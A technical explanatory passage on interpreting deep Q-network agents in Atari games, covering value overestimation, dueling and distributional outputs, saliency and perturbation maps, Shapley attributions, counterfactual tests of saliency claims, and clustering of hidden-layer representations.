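Imagine a state with ten actions, all truly worth 0. The network's ten estimates have independent errors, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the Q-learning target uses the largest of them, and the largest is above 0 unless all ten errors happen to be negative, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. All ten errors fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^{10}$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is

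$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q(s,a)\big] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,dx \approx 1.54.$$

With two actions the figure is 0.56, and with 18, the most that an Atari game offers, it is 1.82.

The bias also occurs when errors aren't normally distributed. For $m$ actions of equal true value with errors drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, van Hasselt and colleagues derive an average excess of $(m-1)/(m+1)$, or 0.82 for ten actions. They also prove that, even without randomness, if the errors for equally good actions add up to zero and their mean square is $C$, the largest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With ten actions and $C = 1$, this minimum is a third, reached when nine estimates are a third too high and one is 3 too low. All these results assume that the actions are equally good. If one action is far better than the rest, its estimate is almost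 always the largest and the bias nearly disappears.

Making a network more flexible doesn't prevent overestimation. In a demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted one polynomial per action to exact values at a handful of states. All ten actions had the same true value, but each fit left out a different pair of neighbouring states, so the curves differed in the gaps. The maximum of the ten estimates was above the true value at almost every state. More flexible polynomials matched every sample but overestimated more between samples.

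The bias then spreads through the targets. Suppose the maximum in every state is too high by $b$, on top of an error $e$ that the estimates inherit from later states. Then $e = \gamma(e + b)$, so $e = \gamma b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $e$ is 99 times $b$, so a bias of 0.01 per state grows to about 1. Real errors vary from state to state, so this is only a rough guide.

If the two networks in Double DQN's target had independent errors, the expected value in the ten-action example would be 0, the correct value. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected value is $1.54\rho$, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 1.39 of the original 1.54. The correlation is likely to be high because one network is an older copy of the other.

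### Estimated and actual returns

Van Hasselt and colleagues made the classic comparison of Q-values with actual returns in 2015. At regular intervals during training, they tested the agent for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest Q-value in each state it visited. Afterwards they ran the best policy from training and recorded the discounted returns it earned. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so far that the plots needed a logarithmic scale, and the agent's score fell as they rose. Double DQN's estimates ended much closer to its returns. Its median score over the 49 games was also higher, at 114.7 per cent against DQN's 93.5, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester 100.

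The bias persists in more recent measurements. Nagarajan and colleagues tested Double DQN on 57 games and found that it overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the 2015 agents had never scored a point. Their own two-headed agent overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57. In their 2026 mean-expansion experiments, DQN with a modern optimizer overestimated in all 57.

Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that overestimation can help or harm an agent's play, depending on the situation. When they gave each of the two Q-functions its own network, the agent's estimates were often too low. When they also gave each network its own replay buffer, the estimates fell further and the scores dropped substantially.

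These measurements are averages of estimate minus return, so overestimates and underestimates cancel, and the average can be small even when the errors in particular states are large. The measurements also cover only the actions that the agent took during testing, which were nearly all greedy. This leaves the Q-values of rejected actions almost unchecked, yet an explanation such as "right was worth 3 less than left" relies on one of them. Checking that value requires forcing the agent to go right, then letting it play on greedily and recording the return.

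### Correct actions with wrong values

Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state doesn't change their order. For any $c(s)$, which may differ from state to state,

$$\arg\max_a \big[Q(s,a) + c(s)\big] = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

Van Hasselt and colleagues note that DQN played Pong optimally even though its values were slightly too high. Much larger errors can also be harmless, but tiny ones do harm if they affect one action more than another. In the table below, the true values have the same level and gap as the averages for the Seaquest agent in the previous section.

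| | Left | Right | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 15.04 | 15.00 | Left |
| Network A | 30.04 | 30.00 | Left |
| Network B | 15.01 | 15.03 | Right |

Network A makes the right move even though its Q-values are about twice the true return, while Network B makes the wrong move with Q-values that are off by only 0.03. Good play is therefore no evidence that the level of the Q-values is right. It is only weak evidence about the differences between them, since any change that leaves the best action with the highest Q-value leaves the behaviour the same.

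Training does partly constrain the level of the Q-values. If the original Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, the shifted ones satisfy it only if $c(s) = \gamma\, c(s')$ for every transition from $s$ to $s'$. In the three-cell corridor, the step out of cell 3 has a fixed target of 1, so the shift must be 0 there and therefore in the other cells too. But the corridor agent walked perfectly long before its values had settled, and a deep network's values may never settle. A shared shift that remains can also change a saliency map without changing any action.

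### What the number counts

Because DQN clips rewards, even a perfectly accurate Q-value is not a forecast of the game score. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, still lists clipping among DQN's basic techniques. Suppose one action immediately earns a single reward of 100 points, while another earns 10 points on each of two successive steps, and no rewards follow in either case. Clipping reduces each reward to 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the first action is worth 1 and the second is worth $1 + 0.99 = 1.99$. A network with no estimation error would therefore prefer the second action, even though it earns 20 points instead of 100.

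A discounted Q-value combines the size, probability and delay of rewards into one number, so an interpreter can't separate them from the value alone. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Q-value of 0.5 could mean an even chance of a reward of 1 now or a certain reward of 1 in 69 steps, since $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$.

An upper bound on the return can reveal some overestimates without any play. If no reward exceeds 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no return can exceed $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$, so any Q-value above 100 is too high. Lower Q-values have to be compared with returns in the same units. Nagarajan and colleagues clipped and discounted the test returns before making this comparison, and they point out that such returns are often much smaller than raw scores. Comparing Q-values with raw scores could therefore make a network that overestimates returns appear to underestimate them hugely.

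### What the value stream of a dueling network outputs

Despite its name, the value stream of a dueling network with centred advantages outputs the mean of the Q-values rather than the state's value under the agent's policy. If the three Q-values in a state are 10, 8 and 0, the value stream outputs 6 and the centred advantages are 4, 2 and −6. But the agent will take the first action, so by the network's own estimates the state is worth 10 under the agent's policy, and the true advantages are 0, −2 and −10.

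The 6 is the estimated return from choosing one action at random and playing greedily afterwards. The agent chooses at random only when it explores, so the 6 does not describe the policy the agent follows.

Wang and colleagues describe the outputs of the two streams as off by a constant, but the offset is constant only across the actions within one state. In a second state where all three Q-values are 7, the value stream outputs 7, so the offset is zero. A researcher who used the value stream to find the agent's best situations would therefore rank the second state above the first, although the agent can expect 10 in the first and 7 in the second.

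The stream also depends on which buttons are available. If the designer adds a fourth button that does the same as the worst one, the Q-values become 10, 8, 0 and 0, and their mean drops to 4.5, even though the agent's prospects haven't changed. This matters in practice on Atari, where researchers often give every agent all 18 actions whether or not the game uses them. In their 2026 paper, Nagarajan and colleagues call the two outputs a baseline and residuals, which are better names. To find the value of the state under greedy play, an interpreter can take the highest Q-value.

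### Two distributions with the same mean

Suppose "left" always leads to a return of 4, and "right" leads to 10 or −2 with equal probability. An accurate DQN agent outputs 4 for both actions. A distributional agent such as C51 would show a 100% chance of 4 for "left", and a 50% chance each of 10 and −2 for "right". An interpreter could see from this that "right" never returns 4 and gives a negative return half the time.

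The distribution also allows a stricter test. Over 100 playthroughs that start with "right", a forecast of 4 passes if the average return is close to 4. The full distribution passes only if about half the returns are near 10 and half near −2. A network could easily predict the mean correctly but get the rest of the distribution wrong.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reading risk from these outputs requires care. One reason is that the distribution covers discounted returns, so an agent that is certain to get exactly one reward of 1 still has a spread of returns if its arrival time varies. The two pictures also wouldn't explain a choice between "left" and "right" here, because the usual agents act only on the mean.

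### Summaries that select states by their Q-values

Some explanation methods use Q-values to choose what to show people. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a program that cuts a short film of an agent's most important moments. It scores each state by the gap between the best and the worst Q-value:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

The program treats a state as important if a wrong action there would lose a lot of reward. It watches the agent play and keeps a fixed number of clips. When a new state scores higher than the least important clip, the program replaces that clip with one of the new state. In the original experiments, it watched 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each. Because the most important moments of a game often look alike, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the collection, and replaces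 that one if the new state scores higher.

Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' abilities better from these films than from baseline summaries, but those agents did not use deep networks. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, adapted the method to DQN and tested it on Ms. Pac-Man. They trained one agent on the ordinary score and a second with reward only for eating power pills, which briefly let the player eat ghosts. They trained a third on the ordinary score with an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

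In this study, 133 people watched videos of the three agents. Some saw five moments that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected, and others saw five drawn at random from recorded play. Half of each group also saw saliency maps. The viewers picked up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and they chose which of two agents they would rather have play on their behalf. Huber and colleagues report that viewers of the selected moments scored significantly higher at picking the objects. Among people who saw no saliency maps, viewers of the selected moments also scored significantly higher at choosing between agents.

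Any error that is the same for every action, even a gross overestimate, cancels out of the score $I(s)$. But the score depends on the lowest Q-value, which belongs to an action the agent takes only when exploring, so that estimate may rest on little data. The score can also be high in states where the agent has no real decision to make. With Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, it is 10, although the first two actions are almost equally good. With Q-values of 10, 7 and 6, it is only 4, although choosing the best action matters much more there. The gap between the best and second-best Q-values is 0.1 in the first state and 3 in the second, so it would rank them the other way round.

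The user study doesn't test whether the Q-values are accurate forecasts, and it doesn't need to, because the Q-values only determined which moments of the agent's behavior the viewers saw. If the Q-values are poor, the film shows duller moments, but it still shows what the agent did.

### One Q-value for each source of reward

Reward decomposition opens up the Q-value itself. The designer splits the reward into sources, for instance $r = r_{\text{pellets}} + r_{\text{ghosts}}$, and the agent learns a separate Q-value $Q_i$ for each source $i$. Since expected returns add up, so do their estimates, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. Suppose the network outputs these values:

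| | Pellets | Ghosts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Right | 8 | −4 | 4 |

A plain Q-network would show only the sums. With the separate parts, an interpreter can see that "left" has the higher total because it is 3 better on ghosts and only 2 worse on pellets.

The parts are comparable only if they all describe the same future behaviour. Each target must therefore use the action $a^*$ that has the highest sum in the next state:

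$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s', a').$$

Taking a separate maximum for each source would instead combine the pellet value of going right with the ghost value of going left. In the table, the two maxima add up to $8 - 1 = 7$, more than the total value of either action.

In a 2019 study by Anderson and colleagues, described by Huber and colleagues, reward decomposition significantly improved people's answers when they were asked to work out an agent's strategy. This is some evidence that the split helps people understand an agent, but it doesn't show that the parts are accurate. Good play is even weaker evidence of accuracy for the parts than for their sum. Adding 3 to the pellet values and subtracting 3 from the ghost values leaves every sum unchanged, so such an error can be found only by comparing each part with the return from its own source.

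The method also requires someone to name the sources before training, and it produces a different agent. A researcher who already has a plain DQN agent can't recover the parts from its outputs, because many splits give the same total.

### From a Q-value to a goal

It is tempting to go one step further and treat a high Q-value as a sign of what the agent wants. The definition stands in the way. For an agent that follows a policy $\pi$,

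$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a] + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $s'$. The number mixes the reward, the way the environment responds and the agent's own later choices.

Agents can have the same Q-value for the same action for different reasons. Suppose an agent is in front of a door with a coin behind it. Opening the door brings no reward, taking the coin ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the Q-value of "open" is 4.5, the coin could be worth 10 while the door sticks half the time and ends the episode, which gives $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10$. The door could also always open, with a coin worth only 5. Or the coin could be worth 10 and the agent could be a Deep SARSA agent whose exploration makes it leave without the coin half the time.

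The door itself brings no reward in any of these cases. Its Q-value is high because of what usually comes next. Reward decomposition partly helps, since it would attribute the 4.5 to the coin. But the coin's Q-value would still combine how much the coin is worth with how likely the agent is to get it.

The Ms. Pac-Man study shows a more workable way to identify an agent's goals, which is to infer them from its behavior. Huber and colleagues found that the selected films helped viewers identify what the agents were pursuing, such as the power pills. The researchers could check the viewers' answers because they had set the rewards themselves. Nobody could check answers this way for an agent whose reward is unknown.

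Interventions can narrow the possibilities. If a researcher removes the coin in plain view of the agent and the Q-value of "open" stays at 4.5, the network is responding to the door, or to something that usually appears with it. If the value drops, the estimate depends on the coin, but this doesn't show that the agent would look for another way in. To test that, the researcher has to lock the door, leave a longer route open and see where the agent goes.

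## What do saliency maps and other attributions show about a Q-network?

Removing the coin and checking how the Q-value of "open" changes tests one object, which the researcher chose in advance. An attribution method runs a similar test on every part of the input and gives each part a score. For an agent that plays from pixels, researchers usually draw the scores over the screen as a saliency map and read the bright regions as what the agent is looking at. This reading needs care because the scores depend on which output the researcher picks and how she alters the image, including the colour of the patch she uses to cover parts of it.

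### Three ways to compute an attribution

A gradient map scores each pixel $s_i$ by the size of the derivative of a chosen action's Q-value with respect to that pixel, $|\partial Q(s,a)/\partial s_i|$. One backward pass through the network gives all the scores, so gradient maps take little compute. But a derivative only describes the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a coin of brightness $x$ contributes $5\min(1, 2x)$ to the Q-value. At full brightness, $x = 1$, the derivative is 0 because dimming the coin slightly doesn't change the Q-value, but blacking it out lowers the Q-value by 5.

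A perturbation map measures how the network's output responds to larger changes in the image. The researcher covers or blurs a patch of the screen, runs the altered image $s'$ through the network and records how far the output moves, for example $Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)$. She repeats this for patches across the whole screen. The method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works on many kinds of agent, but she has to choose the size of the patch and what to put in it.

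Covering one thing at a time goes wrong when two things matter together. Suppose the Q-value of "open" depends as follows on whether the door and the coin are visible:

| Visible | Q-value of "open" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Door only | 2 |
| Coin only | 1 |
| Both | 6 |

With both in view, hiding the door costs 5 and hiding the coin costs 4. Together that makes 9, more than the whole Q-value. Shapley values avoid this double counting. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among players who cooperate. The method reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds when its turn comes. The door adds 2 if it comes first and $6 - 1 = 5$ if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. The coin adds 1 or 4, which gives 2.5, and the two scores sum to 6. In general,

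$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of features and $v(C)$ is the output when only the features in $C$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. A DQN input has $84 \times 84 \times 4 = 28{,}224$ numbers and therefore $2^{28{,}224}$ subsets, so for inputs of this size researchers have to estimate the sum from a sample.

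### Two maps of one agent

The saliency map of a dueling network depends heavily on the output chosen. Wang and colleagues drew gradient maps of a trained agent in Enduro, using $|\nabla_s V(s)|$ for the value stream and $|\nabla_s A(s,a^*)|$ for the advantage stream, where $a^*$ is the action with the highest advantage. The value map was bright on the score and along the road, particularly at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly blank while the road ahead was clear, and became bright when a car was immediately in front.

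These pictures fit the roles the designers intended for the two streams. The gradient shows only that a slight change to the road pixels would change $V$, which is a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues' statement that the value stream "pays attention" to the road. Their paper also shows only two moments of play by one trained agent.

The network subtracts the mean of the $A$ outputs before using them, so a change that raises them all equally has no effect on any Q-value. If the advantage map uses the outputs from before this subtraction, as the formula suggests, some of its bright pixels may not affect the choice of action.

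In an ordinary DQN agent, a saliency map of the chosen action's Q-value combines the input's influence on the mean Q-value across actions with its influence on the difference between the chosen action's Q-value and that mean. A researcher can separate the two by drawing a map for each.

### A good state or a good action?

Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, made this ambiguity the centre of their study. A Q-value encodes both how good the state is and how good the action is, and people who draw saliency maps of value-based agents often ignore the distinction. They compared five perturbation methods, which alter the image and score the result in different ways:

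| Method | Alteration | Score of a pixel or region |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | A patch of one colour | Fall in the chosen action's Q-value |
| Noise Sensitivity | A blurred circle | Half the sum of squared changes in all the Q-values |
| RISE | Random masks over the whole screen | Average Q-value of the chosen action, giving more weight to masks that leave the pixel visible |
| LIME | Random sets of similar-looking regions blacked out | Weight of the region in a simple model, such as a linear one, fitted to the outputs |
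| SARFA | A patch or a blurred circle | Fall in the chosen action's softmax probability, adjusted for changes among the other actions |

A small example shows how far apart the scores can be. Suppose an agent in Pac-Man chooses "left" because there is a ghost on the right, and a researcher hides first the displayed score and then the ghost:

| | Left | Right | Occlusion | Noise | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
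| Full screen | 10 | 9 | | | |
| Score hidden | 6 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Ghost hidden | 10.5 | 11.5 | −0.5 | 3.25 | 0.63 |

Hiding the displayed score lowers both Q-values by 4 and doesn't change the agent's choice, while hiding the ghost reverses it. Yet Occlusion Sensitivity gives the ghost a negative saliency value, lower than it would give empty background, and Noise Sensitivity also ranks the displayed score far above the ghost.

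SARFA ranks them the other way because it turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, and a shift shared by every action leaves those probabilities unchanged. If $\Delta p$ is the fall in the chosen action's probability, the score is

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p},$$

where $K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their probabilities relative to one another, and smaller if they don't. In the example there is only one other action, so $K = 1$. Hiding the ghost lowers the probability of "left" from 0.73 to 0.27, which gives 0.63.

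### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

A saliency map can't explain what a network has learned if it would look much the same for an untrained network. Huber and colleagues tested for this on four DQN agents, one each for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew a new map after each step. If a map depends on the learned weights, it should change a great deal. Adebayo and colleagues had proposed this test for image classifiers in 2018.

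Most of the methods passed across 1,000 states per game, but Noise Sensitivity's saliency maps changed too little when the researchers randomised the output layer. Blacking out the circles instead of blurring them made almost no difference, while scoring only the chosen action's Q-value, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, largely fixed the problem. The researchers suspect that the original formula, which sums over all actions, measures a general disturbance in the outputs rather than effects specific to the action under study.

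LIME did badly on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares edges. This is probably harmless, because LIME divides a given screen into the same regions whatever the network's weights are, so the outlines of those regions appear in every map of that screen.

This test only rules out maps that don't depend on the network. A second test checks whether the brightest pixels have the most influence on the agent's output. The researchers started from a screen of all black or random noise. They uncovered 84 of its 7,056 pixels at a time, brightest on the map first, and recorded the output after each step. If the map ranks the pixels well, the output rises early, so the area under its curve is large.

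To deal with the ambiguity, they recorded two outputs. To estimate how good the state is, they divided the chosen action's Q-value by its value on the full screen. To estimate how good the action is, they took the difference between that Q-value and the mean over all actions. They first tried 4,918 combinations of settings across the five methods and kept the best that took at most about three seconds per map. The settings mattered a lot. Widening Occlusion Sensitivity's black patches from one pixel to two changed its combined tuning score from 6.76 to 2.33.

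The table gives Huber and colleagues' average areas for Pac-Man. Higher is better within a column, but the Q-value and advantage columns are on different scales.

| Method | Q-value, black start | Q-value, noise start | Advantage, black start | Advantage, noise start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patch | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patch | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
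| SARFA, black circle | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circle | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (SLIC regions) | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches had the best Q-value score when the screen started black, but did worse than a random map when the screen started as noise. Grey patches reversed this result. SARFA with blur did well only from a noisy start, although blurring is supposed to make a method less dependent on colour. RISE came closest to working in every condition, but its scores were well below the best in each.

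The best method also depended on the output being explained. Occlusion Sensitivity did best on the Q-value and SARFA on the advantage. None of the SARFA maps of Pac-Man that the researchers looked at marked the displayed score, while all the other methods frequently did. This is expected from the formulas, because the score is a good clue to how much reward is still to come, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

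The results were more mixed in the other games. In Breakout, LIME was best on most of the measures. One version averaged 7.48 on the Q-value from a black start, against 2.13 for random maps, but its standard deviation across states was 9.6, so individual maps could score far from the average. For the advantage from a noisy start, random maps narrowly beat every method in the main comparison in both Frostbite (0.40 against 0.38) and Space Invaders (0.89 against 0.87). Grey occlusion and blurred SARFA, which the researchers added afterwards, beat the random maps on this measure in both games.

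Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods finds "the most relevant region" in general. Because Pac-Man's background is black, covering an object with a black patch in effect deletes it. SARFA with black circles therefore shows which objects' presence mattered for the choice of action, and Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches shows which objects' presence mattered for the evaluation of the state. Huber and colleagues advise choosing a question first and then looking for settings that suit it. Adjusting the settings until the maps look reasonable can produce convincing maps that don't match the network.

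Another weakness of the numbers is that every curve in the test starts from a fully blacked-out or noisy screen. The agents never saw such screens in training, so their Q-values there were unconstrained, and some agents gave these screens a higher value than the real screen. The comparison also uses four trained agents, one per game, so it can't show how the maps vary between training runs.

### Behaviour, performance and value estimation

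Shapley values have the same problem in another form, because a trained network has no setting for "feature unknown". *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) first distinguishes three things an attribution might explain: behaviour (the probability that the agent takes an action), performance (the average return of its policy) and value estimation (the return it predicts). Each requires a different $v(C)$ and so produces different Shapley values.

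Their running example is a self-driving car that passes two junctions. The sign at the first reads "right, 10 miles", and the car turns right. The sign at the second reads "left, 2 miles", and the car turns left and arrives. Each move costs 1 and arriving earns 10, with no discounting. Both roads out of the first junction are equally long. Suppose that the car follows the arrow when it can see one, ignores the distance, and otherwise turns at random. The Shapley values are then:

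| | Arrow | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: turning right at the first junction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Performance at the first junction | 0 | 0 |
| Performance at the second junction | 5 | 0 |

At the first junction, the arrow determines which way the car goes but doesn't affect the return, because both roads are equally good. At the second, hiding the arrow lowers the expected return from 9 to 4, so its attribution is 5. The distance affects neither the car's behaviour nor its performance, but it helps predict the return, because a car 2 miles from its destination has a higher expected return than one 10 miles away.

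A saliency map of a DQN agent's Q-value explains the agent's estimate of its return, not the return it actually earns, which may be much lower. The map explains the agent's behaviour only to the extent that the bright features change one action's Q-value relative to the others.

Beechey and colleagues handle unknown features by averaging over the states the agent visits that share the known features. The car sees only two signs, so the distance alone is enough to identify the junction. The averaging therefore gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each for the right turn, even if the car's program never reads the distance.

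The alternative is to fill in the unknown feature with values from other states, whether or not they fit the known features. A feature that the policy ignores then always scores 0. But this requires querying the policy in situations that can't occur, such as a right arrow at 2 miles, much as perturbation maps require running the network on screens that would never appear in the game. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the average over visited states, and they warn that users need to know which assumption was used to compute the scores. They wrote the car's policy in the junction example by hand, so the example clarifies what the scores mean but gives no evidence about what Q-networks learn.

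To explain a choice between two actions, a researcher can also attribute the gap in their values, $Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$. VisionMask, a recent method, explains the chosen action by comparing it with the alternatives too.

SILVER and ReShap, also recent, fit a simple surrogate policy to trained agents, including DQN agents. A surrogate that picks the same actions as a DQN agent shows which action has the highest Q-value in each state, but not how large the Q-values are. It may also choose those actions in a different way. Until somebody changes a sign, a rule that reads only the distance, turning right at 10 miles and left at 2, would make the same turns as the car that reads only the arrow.

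### From a bright region to a claim about the agent

Even a saliency map that ranks pixels perfectly gives information only about pixels. A claim such as "the agent has learned to aim at tunnels" is about objects and strategy, so a researcher has to infer it from the map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had made such inferences. In a set of 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about how agents behave. Those 11 papers made 46 such claims, all about Atari games.

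In all 46 claims, the bright regions were taken to show the agent's focus. Forty of the claims included a proposed explanation of what the agent had learned. Three of the 46 came with a further experiment, and the reading of the Enduro maps was not one of them. Some of the claims would be hard to test. According to one, an agent in the diving game Seaquest had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. According to another, an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when it has only 13 cars left to overtake.

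Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour. A researcher can use a claim in that form to predict what should happen if the objects move. Atrey and colleagues test the prediction by changing the game's state, meaning the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks from which the program draws the screen. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the state directly. The network then receives a screen drawn by the game itself, without grey squares or blurred patches.

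The change must also preserve the concept being tested. Reflecting the Breakout wall moves a tunnel to the other side but keeps it a tunnel. Teleporting the player is riskier because it may change several relevant things at once.

They trained their agents with A2C, a policy-gradient method like PPO, so the agents were not Q-networks, although they used DQN's convolutional design. They appear to have trained one agent for each of two games, Breakout and Amidar. They call the choice of agent arbitrary because they were testing the method of explanation. That reasoning is fair, but the particular findings below were shown only for two A2C agents.

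### The Breakout tunnel

In an ordinary frame of Breakout, the saliency map was bright on the tunnel through the bricks, as expected if the agent were aiming at it. Atrey and colleagues then reflected the wall from left to right, once on its own and once together with the ball and paddle. If the network had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright region should have moved with the tunnel, but the same pattern did not appear at the new location in either case.

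They also slid the wall sideways by varying amounts. Saliency on the tunnel weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. The paddle's position on the right of the screen might have explained this, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left. The pattern still wasn't symmetrical. They conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location, and that the original map had made it look like a response to tunnels.

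This is good evidence that this agent has no general tunnel detector. It is weaker evidence about strategy, because the experiment measured only the saliency maps, not how the agent played. The agent might still send the ball through a tunnel on the other side, or it might have learned to exploit tunnels only where they usually opened during training. To find out, a researcher would have to continue the game from the reflected position and see where the ball goes.

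### Score and enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of passages and avoids enemies. The maps marked the displayed score about as strongly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its position on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 at intervals, changing it to random numbers, freezing it for the whole game, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

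All four changes affected the reward the agent collected over the first 1,000 steps, mostly because it died early. Yet the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in normal play. For maps that mask whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The maps were therefore almost no help in predicting when the agent was about to play badly.

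The maps were partly accurate. They highlighted the score, and altering the score changed the agent's performance, so the score mattered to this network. But the maps couldn't show how the network used it.

During play in Amidar, enemies seemed to become brighter on the saliency maps as they approached. This suggested a second hypothesis, that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies in order to avoid them. In 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent relation between saliency and distance, with correlations for the five enemies between −0.30 and 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations stayed within 0.07 of zero.

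Atrey and colleagues also report no correlation for the maps that blur parts of the screen, but their appendix gives correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so each of the five enemies did tend to be somewhat brighter when it was nearer. Moving the enemies removed most of this correlation. Only one of the five still showed a statistically detectable effect, with a correlation of −0.13. The impression from watching was therefore partly correct for this kind of map, but there is little sign that distance itself caused the brightness.

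### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Huber and colleagues fairly object that when a hypothesis fails this kind of test, the map may have misrepresented the network, or a person may have misread an accurate map. The Breakout experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Tests such as randomising the weights or uncovering the pixels check only the map, so it is best to use both kinds of test.

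Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful as an exploratory tool for suggesting what to test. Without the maps, few people would have thought of altering the score in Amidar, since a human player hardly needs it. Breakout is a similar case. After the agent clears the first wall, it faces a second, and only the score distinguishes the two screens. One team in the review noticed that a DQN agent's maps highlighted the score and proposed training an agent that never sees those pixels.

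The three claims in the review that did come with an experiment show how well this can work. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps suggested that an agent had memorised positions. When the researchers put an extra pellet next to its usual path, the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, an agent seemed to have a fixed strategy of shooting from the far left, which suited the triangular formation of the enemy ships. When the researchers turned the formation upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. In Seaquest, generated screens that favoured each action often showed the submarine low on oxygen, although the only sensible action then is to surface. This suggested that the agent had not learned to go up for air, and when the researchers watched it play, it died mostly of suffocation. The experiments supported all three hypotheses, but researchers may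 be less inclined to publish hypotheses that fail such tests.

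## What do the hidden layers represent, and does the algorithm change it?

A saliency map connects a Q-network's output to its input and leaves out the layers in between. In DQN, the last of these layers has 512 units, so every game screen produces a list of 512 numbers there. This list is the state's representation, written $h(s)$, and each Q-value is a weighted sum of it plus a constant:

$$Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a.$$

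Two states with nearly the same activity in this layer therefore get nearly the same Q-values. States with very different activity can also get the same Q-values, because different lists can add up to the same total. When a researcher finds a group of states with similar activity, their similar Q-values are expected, so it is more interesting to ask what else they have in common.

### Clusters of game states

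In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded this layer's activity in 120,000 states per game while DQN agents played Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. They drew each state as a point on a map using t-SNE, which places two points close together if the layer's activity in those states was similar. Then they coloured the points by facts about the game, such as the ball's position or the number of bricks left, and looked at the screens in each cluster.

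In Breakout, three clusters held states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. Once play entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished. It then passed through one narrow region of the map into a second group of clusters, which differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks. Zahavy and colleagues interpret this as a two-stage policy and say DQN learns an internal model of the game without being explicitly trained to.

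The maps support the first claim better than the second. The one-way passage between the groups follows partly from the rules of Breakout, since a finished tunnel stays open. An untrained network would also produce some clusters, because random filters respond similarly to similar screens. Better evidence seems to come from a bug in the game that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. These states had their own cluster, with high Q-values like those for a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the representation follows the dynamics of the game and not only the pixels. But the ball's position is visible on the screen, so the network could have learned to assign a high value to a ball in that place without modelling how it got there.

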